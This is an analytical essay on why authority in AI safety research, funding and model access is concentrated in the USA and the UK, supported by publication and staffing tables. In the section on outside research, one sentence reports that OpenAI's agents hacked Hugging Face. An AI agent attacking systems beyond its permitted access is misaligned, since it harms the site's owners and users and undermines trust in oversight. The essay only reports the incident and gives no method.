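# The geographic imbalance of authority in AI safety: why the USA and the UK lead

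## What AI safety means and what makes a source authoritative

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Most of its best-known institutions, funders and experts are in the United States and the United Kingdom, although researchers in many other countries also publish on it. Governments and companies elsewhere often rely on tests, definitions and advice from those two countries, and people disagree about whether that is a problem. How large the imbalance looks depends on how one defines AI safety and authority. A much-cited university, a regulator and a government testing laboratory, for example, have authority for different reasons.

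### The broad and the narrow sense

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the simplest definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, where a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as work on AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape human control. It excludes research with aims other than reducing harm, such as research on whether an institution may legitimately hand decisions to a machine, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

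The narrow sense covers misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend), loss of control, dangerous misuse and other catastrophic risks from highly capable AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many people in the field accept the broad definition in principle but follow the narrow one in practice. Their example of the broad usage is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the early technical agenda and described its subject broadly as unintended and harmful behaviour. For the narrow usage, they cite the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers whose founders justified it mainly by the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation. They also quote writers who use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most tasks. The two philosophers chose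 all these quotations themselves. Prominent organisations clearly use the narrow sense, but how many working researchers do so is still an open question.

Their case for the broad definition rests on two tests. First, a good definition should explain why the accepted topics of a field belong together. The narrow definition does this badly because much of the core technical work has no special link to catastrophe. Methods for protecting a model against attack, or for understanding its internal workings, also apply to present systems and ordinary harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text in its training data. Second, a good definition should help to reduce harm. A research community that looks only at future catastrophes gives other projects lower priority before examining their merits, and it keeps people who understand present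 harms out of policy discussions. They argue that treating AI safety as a branch of engineering and discounting work that uses other methods has the same effects.

People who worry most about catastrophe will object that a broad field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it would not. Their reply depends on a community being able to compare, for example, a reduction in biased lending with a small reduction in the chance of human extinction. There is no agreed method for doing this, which gives defenders of the narrow sense a reasonable argument for a separate field with its own standards.

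The choice of definition also determines who counts as an AI safety researcher. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. On that basis, its *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. This total includes work by scholars who measure gender bias in translation software, whom the narrow definition excludes. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in AI safety had criticised the broader usage and others had welcomed it. A count based on the broad definition cannot show where the narrow field is centred.

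Lawmakers have faced the same choice. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a Californian bill about models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could satisfy only one of the two. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different communities to cooperate around it without agreeing on its meaning. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, used that looseness at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. She asked whether being threatened by an abusive partner with explicit deepfake photographs is not existential for a woman.

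AI ethics is a neighbouring field with its own community. Its researchers study discrimination, privacy loss and decisions for which nobody is accountable, and they meet at conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values the objective represents. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword and traced co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category. Yet 51% of those authors had used terms from both keyword lists, so the communities are less separate than their collaborations suggest. Much of AI ethics also falls under the broad sense of AI safety.

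### Four kinds of authority

Authority is the standing that leads people to cite, consult or obey a source. In AI safety, it can come from citations, a reputation for expertise, official power to set rules, or access to models that others cannot test.

Citations are the easiest sign of authority to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* tables cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and class an article as highly cited if it is among the 10% most cited of its year. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 145 highly cited articles, more than any other organisation, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with 126. These citations give Tsinghua little other authority. Like any university, it makes no rules for AI companies. It also could not test Claude Mythos 5.1, a model that the American company Anthropic released in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and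 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic made clear at the time that no organisation outside the United States had access. Citation tables do not record whether governments ask Tsinghua's researchers for advice.

Whether experts are consulted depends on their reputation. Geoffrey Irving was no longer chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, when he told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) still reported his warning as an expert's judgement. Some experts are consulted on a narrower range of questions. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics. Hakim (a pseudonym), an Ethiopian who works in Europe, described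 being invited to an international panel as an expert and then treated as a spokesperson for Africa. The moderator kept asking about AI regulation there, as though the continent's more than 50 countries had one policy.

Office is the power to make rules that bind others. The European Union's AI Act gives its officials that power whether or not anyone cites their research or values their opinion. They can designate a model as a systemic risk, for example, though The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted in May 2026 that they had not yet done so. That spring they could not test the model that worried them most, Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, but The Decoder's *The EU wants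 to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that only the British institute had been able to test the model directly. Germany's federal cybersecurity office had learned something from Anthropic about how the model worked but had no access either, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

The EU's position improved somewhat in September, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a newer version, Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) added that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1.

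The UK AI Security Institute has a level of access to AI models that most other public bodies lack. In December 2026 it announced that two models from the American company OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. A researcher who has only the safeguarded version of a model cannot repeat such a test and has to rely on the institute's account of the result.

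Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by ITPro. The institute regained access after 17 days, and Butcher cites a Telegraph report that credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister. British authority in the field therefore depends in part on decisions by the US government and American companies.

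### What it means to come from a country

People who say that a paper or an expert comes from a certain country may be referring to the author's nationality, where the employer or funder is based, or where the work was published. The Emerging Technology Observatory goes by employer, although it loosely calls this "author nationality" in its explanatory notes. It counts an article for a country if at least one author belongs to an organisation there. An article by a Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts for the United States, and an article with one author in London and another in Delhi counts for both Britain and India.

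The four can easily differ. Kwali, another of Radiya-Dixit and Christin's interviewees, is a Nigerian who works in Namibia. Kwali told them that American agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fund much of the public health data there. Suppose Kwali used such American funding to write a paper on AI and those data. The paper would be Nigerian by nationality, Namibian by employer and American by funding. If it appeared in the proceedings of an American association, it would also be American by place of publication. The Observatory would list it only under Namibia.

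The right method depends on the question. Employers' addresses show where the posts and institutions are. Funding comes closer to showing who sets the agenda. Ayanda, who teaches at a university in South Africa, told Radiya-Dixit and Christin that researchers who take money from foreign development agencies have to work on what those agencies want, because there is no large local funder to balance them. Nationality matters because a country can supply many researchers to the field and still have few institutions of its own.

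Writers on AI governance often group the countries with less influence as the "Global South" or the "Global Majority". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, used both names in one study. A common United Nations definition of the Global South includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. "Global Majority" refers to roughly the same places and emphasizes that most people live there.

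The terms "Global North" and "Global South" have no firm boundaries. They do not match the hemispheres, since India and China both lie in the northern one, as the Taipei Times (2023) pointed out. Membership is also politically disputed. Palesa, a South African government researcher in Radiya-Dixit and Christin's study, complained that China claims to belong to the Global South while helping to push South Africa around. Counting China as part of the Global South greatly increases the amount of AI safety research attributed to the region, because China ranks second to the United States in the Observatory's count of articles.

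"Global Majority" can also mean people rather than places. In *The Trap of Catchalls*, Jilani recalls a colleague asking her to say "member of the global majority" instead of "people of colour". Palesa had heard the term mainly from scholars who had moved to the Global North. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 had used "Global South" in their own public writing, and many said the research and funding system pressured them to use it.

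### The views in dispute

There are three competing views of the imbalance. The first is that a region gains authority in AI safety by having the companies that build the most capable models, money for research and the chance to test those models. The second is that a small founding community decided early on what counts as AI safety, and so shaped who counts as an expert in it. The third is that every region should have its own experts and a say in the rules, whatever caused the imbalance.

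Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Do citations reflect the quality of research, or the location and language of the people who write it? Do the risks of AI, and the safeguards that work against them, differ between regions? Can a lasting centre of AI safety grow outside the United States and the United Kingdom?

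## How much of the field is based in the USA and the UK

The United States and the United Kingdom have about 72% of the staff at organisations that specialise in AI safety. About a quarter of recent research articles on AI safety, in the broad sense, have an author known to be in one of the two countries. People on all sides of this dispute assume that the field is centred in these countries, but this is only partly true of research articles.

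### Research articles by country

In the 2019–2024 figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the United States and China are well ahead of Germany, the United Kingdom and India, which have almost equal numbers of articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
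| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |

On these figures, Britain is a middling producer. The USA has a large lead, but its output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. Indian researchers published almost sixteen times as many articles in 2024 as in 2019.

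The United States and China both have a larger share of the highly cited articles than of all articles. In both groups, there are about 1.8 American articles for every Chinese one.

None of the ten organisations with the most highly cited articles is British. Seven are American, and the others are Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Among companies, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon published the most articles, and the top ten also includes three Chinese firms and Germany's Robert Bosch. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the companies with the most influence on AI safety, but they published few of the articles that ETO counts. Neither is in the top ten, although Baidu, in tenth place, has only 76 articles.

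China's share is lower in AI safety than in AI research generally. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at 35.9% of all AI publications in 2025, the United States at 12.0%, India at 9.8% and Britain at 2.7%. Those figures come from a different database and counting method, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones above. Other topics in the collection used above offer a fairer comparison. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the 2019–2024 figures in 2026, reports that 19% of articles on autonomy (self-driving vehicles, cooperating robots and similar subjects) have a Chinese author and 18% an American one. For AI in medicine, the figures are 15% and 21%. The American share of AI safety articles is therefore ordinary for an AI topic, and the Chinese share is somewhat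 low.

### How the articles are counted

No journal or catalogue treats AI safety as a separate subject, so ETO wrote its own definition. It covers research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, once they are in real use. This includes research on bias, on explaining a system's decisions, and on keeping a system reliable when its input data are noisy, so a paper on image recognition in bad weather can count. The definition usually excludes research on public policy, such as, probably, a proposal to license the most powerful models.

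Staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was about AI safety. They wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword searches, and used them to roughly label a larger set of articles. ETO trained a statistical model on these rough labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

ETO's *Documentation* of the database gives the model's precision as 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles the model labels as AI safety do not belong there in the staff's judgement. Its recall is 79.8%, so it misses about 20 of every 100 that do belong. The task is hard for people too. When a second reader checked 256 of the articles, the two readers agreed on only 75% of them. Errors of this size make the order of Germany, Britain and India unreliable, since they lie within about 260 articles of each other. The gap between the United States and China is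 too large for such errors to explain, unless the model's error rates differ greatly between the two countries' articles.

Co-authorship also affects the shares. An article counts for every country where it has an author, so national shares can add up to more than 100%, and adding the American and British shares counts their joint articles twice. Hung instead divided each article among its authors. If four authors worked in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States received four-sixths of the article and the other two countries one-sixth each. This method gives less credit to countries whose researchers often join large international teams.

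Missing addresses have the opposite effect. Some articles don't record where their authors work. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the Research Almanac, these articles stay in the worldwide total but may be missing from the national ones, which would make every country's share too small. If a fifth of the articles had no address, the American share of the rest would be 26% rather than 21%. The top ten countries account for only about 56% of the total, even with joint articles counted more than once. Smaller countries must make up part of the remainder, but articles without addresses could also be a sizeable part of it. If highly cited articles have more complete records, that alone would explain some of the higher shares in the last column of the table.

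ETO undercounts Chinese research by an unknown amount, because it includes only articles with an English title or abstract and has lost access to many journals that are available only in China. It also misses reports and blog posts that never reach a scholarly database, and research that companies do not publish. These last two gaps probably exclude more American and British work than Chinese work, because so many of the specialist organisations and frontier laboratories are in the USA and the UK.

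### Whether the American share is falling

Earlier editions of the same count gave the United States a much larger share. For 2017 to 2022, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) put the US share at 40% of all AI safety articles and 58% of the highly cited ones. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put those shares at 30% and 44% for 2018 to 2023, and the latest edition puts them at 21% and 30%. China's share of all articles was 12% in all three editions.

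The American share appears to have halved in two years because the underlying data changed. The 2018–2023 edition contained about 45,000 articles, and 30% of them, or about 13,500, had an American author. The next edition has only 11,829 such articles, though it covers the same years except that 2024 replaced 2018. American researchers published 66% more in 2024 than in 2019, so the replacement should have raised their total, but it fell by roughly 1,700.

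In October 2025, ETO changed how it matches authors to organisations and countries. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the new system, which added more than 3.5 million country records across the whole database and corrected others. ETO warned that some counts would fall as a result. It also dropped Web of Science, a commercial index, and lost about 7% of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so the new matching is more likely to explain the smaller American total.

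The latest edition applies the same method to every year, and it still shows a decline. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while output in each of the other nine leading countries at least doubled, so the American share of the ten countries' combined output must have fallen. This comparison also needs some caution, because ETO warns that its data for the two most recent years may be noticeably incomplete. The decline is credible, but most of the apparent fall from 40% to 21% comes from revisions to the data.

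### Articles that use the words "AI safety"

The broad definition includes many researchers who would never describe their work as AI safety. A search for the phrase itself finds a different group. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, by three researchers in Malaysia (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025), searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It analysed 608 of them from 1995 to June 2025, which it describes as the most cited.

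The United States has 37% of these documents, Britain 19%, Germany 9%, China 8% and India 4%. African countries have about 2% and Latin American countries about 1%. Britain's share is more than four times as large as in the broad count, and China's is smaller. A Chinese paper on whether image classifiers withstand attack counts as AI safety research under the broad definition, but this search misses it unless it uses that phrase.

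There are only 608 documents, so a few people can change the results. The University of Louisville in Kentucky shares first place with Oxford, at 25 documents each. Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, also has 25 documents, so the university's rank evidently reflects his work more than a large research centre. The figures for whole countries are more reliable, but they still favour people who publish in English and use this particular name for their subject.

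### Specialist organisations by country

Specialist organisations are more concentrated than articles. The best available list of them accompanies McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates how many people worked in the field. McAleese found organisations with an AI research tool and estimated their staff, in full-time equivalents (FTE), from their websites. One version of the list has 70 technical organisations with 645 FTE and 45 non-technical organisations, which work on areas such as policy and advocacy, with 489 FTE. Another version has 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTE.

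The list does not give countries, so the table below is an original count based on each organisation's main office, as far as that is publicly known. It leaves out three technical groups that had closed by 2025. Apart Research appears twice in the list, once with 10 FTE and once with 40, and the table uses only the larger figure. This slightly lowers the American and British shares because Apart's staff work in many countries. The technical entries add up to 649 FTE rather than 645, so the corrected total is 614.

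| Main office | Technical organisations | Technical FTE | Non-technical organisations | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 353 | 19 | 155 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 141 | 10 | 146 |
| European Union | 2 | 10 | 4 | 89 |
| China | 1 | 10 | 4 | 35 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Canada | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed or unclear | 14 | 87 | 7 | 54 |
| Total | 66 | 614 | 45 | 489 |

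The United States and Britain together have 80% of the technical staff and 62% of the non-technical staff. Across both lists, they have 795 of 1,103 full-time-equivalent staff, or 72%. Leaving out organisations without a clear main office, such as Apart Research and the forecasting group Epoch AI, raises the share to 83%. A few of the smallest groups may be misclassified, but they are too small to change these shares much.

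About 280 of the 353 FTE American technical staff on the list belong to organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the model-testing group METR and several groups at Berkeley and Stanford. The Bay Area alone has twice as many listed technical staff as the whole of Britain.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, appears on both lists and accounts for 75 FTE, about a quarter of the British total. Google DeepMind accounts for another 40. It counts as British here because its head office is in London, but its parent company is American. Moving it to the American row would reduce Britain's share of all staff from 26% to 22% but would not change the two countries' combined share.

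The largest entry by far in the rest of Europe is the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 FTE. It is part of the European Commission and helps to enforce the AI Act. The only European Union entries on the technical side of the list are two groups in Prague with five FTE each.

None of the listed organisations with a known main office is based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Some distributed organisations may employ people there, but the list doesn't show where their staff are. The two measures differ most clearly for India. Indian researchers wrote nearly as many AI safety articles as British researchers, but the list includes no Indian organisations, while Britain has 287 FTE.

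### How complete the list is

Readers of the list objected that it counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Much of the work happens in university departments and institutes that use other names. One reader, who works on technical safety at a university, suggested looking for missing entries at Chinese research institutes. McAleese accepted that the figure was a proxy for the size of the field.

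The technical list's coverage of universities supports the objection. It includes 13 American university groups, many of them built around a single professor, with a total of about 105 FTE. It includes one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTE. It omits Tsinghua, which leads the world in highly cited articles, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Someone who searched Chinese universities professor by professor, in Chinese, would surely find more groups.

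McAleese's list also omits government institutes in Japan and Canada that appear in *AI Safety Organisations*, a rougher online directory with a stated coverage of 117 organisations in 16 countries. Such omissions make the field outside the USA and the UK look smaller than it is.

Some entries are too large, however. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on risks from very advanced AI, and McAleese agreed that the estimate might be too high. The China AI Safety and Development Association is also listed with 10 FTE, but it is a network of existing institutions and reportedly has no staff of its own.

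If the list had missed ten Chinese university groups of 10 FTE each, China's share would rise from 4% to 12%, and the American and British share would fall from 72% to 66%. For that share to fall to half, the list would have to be missing about 490 FTE in other countries, almost three times the number it now places there, even if it had missed nobody in the United States or Britain. Omissions that large are possible if AI safety is defined broadly enough to include every university laboratory working on reliable or fair AI. They are much less likely among organisations devoted to AI safety in the narrow sense, which the list mainly tries to cover.

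### Articles and organisations compared

The four measures cover different periods and rest on different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The large ones are still informative.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, broad definition | 21% | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| Highly cited articles, broad definition | 30% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
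| Documents that use "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 37% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Staff of specialist organisations | 46% | 26% | 4% | 0% |

The American share is twice as large in the last row as in the first, and the British share is six times as large. China falls from a clear second place to a marginal position. The United States leads on every measure, while Britain's claim to a leading role therefore rests almost entirely on its specialist organisations.

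Under the broad definition of AI safety, at most 36% of highly cited articles have a recorded author in the USA or the UK. Even if a quarter of those articles had no recorded country, the two countries' share of the remainder would stay below half. If citations measure influence, the common claim that most influential work in AI safety is American or British is therefore an exaggeration. The USA and China would be the more accurate pair to name. A high citation count may not reflect better research, since location and language may also affect who gets cited.

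The claim is much stronger for the narrow field. The two countries account for up to 56% of the documents that use the field's name and a large majority of the staff at its specialist organisations. They also have a form of influence that article counts don't measure, because a government that wants an outside group to test a model, or a student who wants a full-time job in the field, will mostly find American and British options.

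Specialist organisations produce only a minority of the research. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety, fairly narrowly defined, from 2019 to mid-2026, according to an automated classification. Only about 600 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. For 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had such a link. These are minimum figures, because the classification covered only organisations on a fixed list. It also sorted papers by organisation, not country, so it doesn't show where the other authors work. Most of the growth is coming from researchers outside the specialist organisations, and as this continues, a list of those organisations will become a poorer guide to the field's geography.

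## The view that authority follows the laboratories, the funding and access to models

One explanation for the concentration of specialist organisations in the USA and the UK is that safety research needs things that few other places have. The argument has five steps:

1. The most serious risks from AI arise in frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.
2. To study those risks well, researchers need access to the models, a lot of computing power and skilled colleagues.
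3. Only a few cities have all three, and most of them are in the USA and the UK.
4. The best research, and the experts whom governments trust, will therefore come mainly from those cities.
5. Money and experienced people are scarce, so spreading them across many countries would slow the work.

Anyone who uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense accepts the first step almost by definition, but a researcher who studies biased lending software has no reason to. The argument therefore explains, at best, who leads the narrow field.

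### The case for working close together

Several people defend parts of the argument in print, but few defend all of it. The clearest statement comes from Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 that looks for theoretical grounds for trusting very advanced AI. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

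They argue that science moves fastest when very talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly", and that few people are well placed to do this work. For example, Timaeus's methods might show when to intervene in a model's training, while the British team's methods might show what behaviour to aim for. If the two groups exchange ideas every six months, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is two or three years away, they will have only four to six exchanges.

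The founders also give a practical reason for building one large organisation. Laboratories may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack good security, and a large group can spread the cost of security over many projects.

Others think that even Berkeley is too far from the laboratories. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, asked why the safety community's shared workplaces were all in Berkeley when so much important AI work happened across the bay in San Francisco. He opened a workplace called Mox in San Francisco in February 2025, and it had more than 40 members within six weeks. Manifold's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), a proposal from the month before Mox opened, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in the city.

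Chen acknowledged that shared offices might encourage groupthink, and that most of the interesting work in San Francisco might happen inside the laboratories. If so, a nearby office would help researchers meet laboratory staff but give them no access to the models.

*There should be more AI safety hubs* argues for spreading the field out. A local workplace would let people with families and established careers join without moving, and separate communities would be less prone to groupthink. The essay concedes that concentration may have large benefits, in which case drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London could do more harm than good. It suggests seven cities for new hubs, all in North America: Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal.

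### What researchers can study from outside

The locations of the frontier laboratories fit the third step fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google and Meta further south in the Bay Area, and Google DeepMind in London. The main exceptions are the Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou and several competitors in Beijing, and Mistral in Paris. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, but their location matters less than who can pay for them, because researchers use them over the internet.

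The second step is weaker, because much research on AI safety needs no special access. According to a recent advertisement for Anthropic's four-month fellowship in such research, fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs (paid online connections to a company's models), and more than 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. Anthropic also provides mentors from its research staff and money for computing, so the programme shows the value of skilled colleagues and funding more than that of privileged access.

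Some work depends on a laboratory's cooperation, such as testing models before release or without safeguards, and investigating accidents inside a company. When a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a Berkeley laboratory, was one of the independent investigators. Such work is a small part of the research literature, but governments and journalists pay close attention to it, so access explains authority better than it explains the quality of research in general.

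### Who pays and where the money goes

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from American funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. It does not sort them by country, so the table adds the location of each funder's main office from public information.

| Funder | Main office | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
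| Coefficient Giving | United States | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | United Kingdom | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | United States | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | Mostly United States | $32m | $138m |

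On these figures, funders based in the United States will provide about 75% of the 2026 total and British ones about 16%. Some money appears twice, because funders also give to each other. The donors' nationalities are a little more varied. Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, is funding about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the table. Manifund estimated its grants at $409 million by adding two public lists, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. That is more than the whole public AI list, which must therefore be incomplete. About $400 million is a reasonable estimate, but it could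 be wrong by tens of millions.

The 2026 figure is a forecast of commitments. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI work this year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Some of this money is for later years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI $68 million over three. Resolution's grant is Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, but $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

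Two of the other forecasts are less reliable. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that covers model safety. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

Neither Manifund nor Coefficient Giving breaks the grants down by the recipient's country. The large grants that Coefficient Giving chose to mention suggest a strong tilt towards California, since Resolution and Redwood alone account for about $230 million. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also made two grants, worth about $1.6 million together, to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workplace. These examples are too few to estimate each country's share.

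Formal rules exclude some applicants but are not the main obstacle. The company Mercor restricts its $5 million safety fund to people in the USA and the UK. Much larger funders have no such rule, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited applications from anywhere in the world. Astralis, a sizeable funder, even works against the concentration by paying for AI safety work in Asia, including China, and in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

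How funders find projects probably matters more. Coefficient Giving usually finds them through its own research, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis also rely mainly on projects they have sought out. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman only 12 days after their first conversation. A researcher in Nairobi whom no grantmaker has heard of is unlikely to have such a conversation.

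The fifth step, about scarcity, needs revision. Coefficient Giving comes closest to defending it when it writes that it will keep refusing even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. But this is a choice between projects, not countries. Money is also not the scarce resource. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and too few people can advise them. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main limit.

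Defenders can argue instead that people are scarce. One grantmaker can supervise a single $70 million grant more easily than seventy $1 million grants in places she does not know, and experienced researchers are also in short supply. This argument is better, but it justifies concentration only while the grantmakers themselves are in a few cities, and a funder with plenty of money and too few staff could hire someone in Bengaluru or São Paulo.

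### Fellowships and visas

Fellowships are a common way into the field, and the main ones bring people to California or London. One of them, MATS, is a research fellowship that has trained more than 500 people since 2021. Its fellows normally work in Berkeley or London, though some work remotely if their mentor agrees. Organisers rarely defend bringing people there as a principle, but MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes daily contact with other fellows and the wider safety community as a core part of the programme.

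MATS does a lot to help foreigners take part. According to its website, the winter 2027 programme provides a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, and covers housing, food, travel and the cost of a J-1 visa, which admits exchange visitors to the United States. People who cannot get an American visa can probably work from the London office instead. All nationalities are eligible, and MATS reported that roughly half its fellows are international.

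Anthropic's fellowship is much harder to enter from abroad. Anthropic does not sponsor visas, and all fellows, including remote ones, must be in the USA, the UK or Canada with permission to work there full-time. An engineer in Bengaluru without that permission cannot take part, although the work mostly uses tools that are available online. The pay is high, at $3,850 a week in the American version of the *AI Safety Fellow* advertisement, so her obstacle is the legal requirement rather than the cost of living.

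BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has moved towards the laboratories. Its *About us* traces the move from reading groups in Cambridge in 2021 to London in 2023 and a San Francisco headquarters in 2026. More than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. For the next stage, BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week in-person fellowship in San Francisco, with flights, housing and food included.

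Free housing covers living costs for a few weeks or months, but a permanent job requires a longer visa and often a family's agreement to move. The effects of these programmes also build up over time. According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have helped to start organisations or research teams. These include Timaeus, whose members have since helped to start Resolution in Berkeley. Talented people are in these cities partly because the training is there, so their presence cannot fully explain the training's location.

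### How Britain gained more authority than its research output suggests

Britain publishes about as many AI safety articles as Germany, but its government has a standing in the field that Germany's lacks. It gained this standing in a few years, starting with the large advantage that DeepMind had been in London since 2010 and had stayed after Google bought it in 2014.

The British government acted before most others, announcing a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. In June, before the government had tested any models, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily promised it early or priority access to theirs for safety research.

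The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 gave Britain a diplomatic role as well. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which could begin such tests at once. Summit participants also commissioned an international scientific report on the risks.

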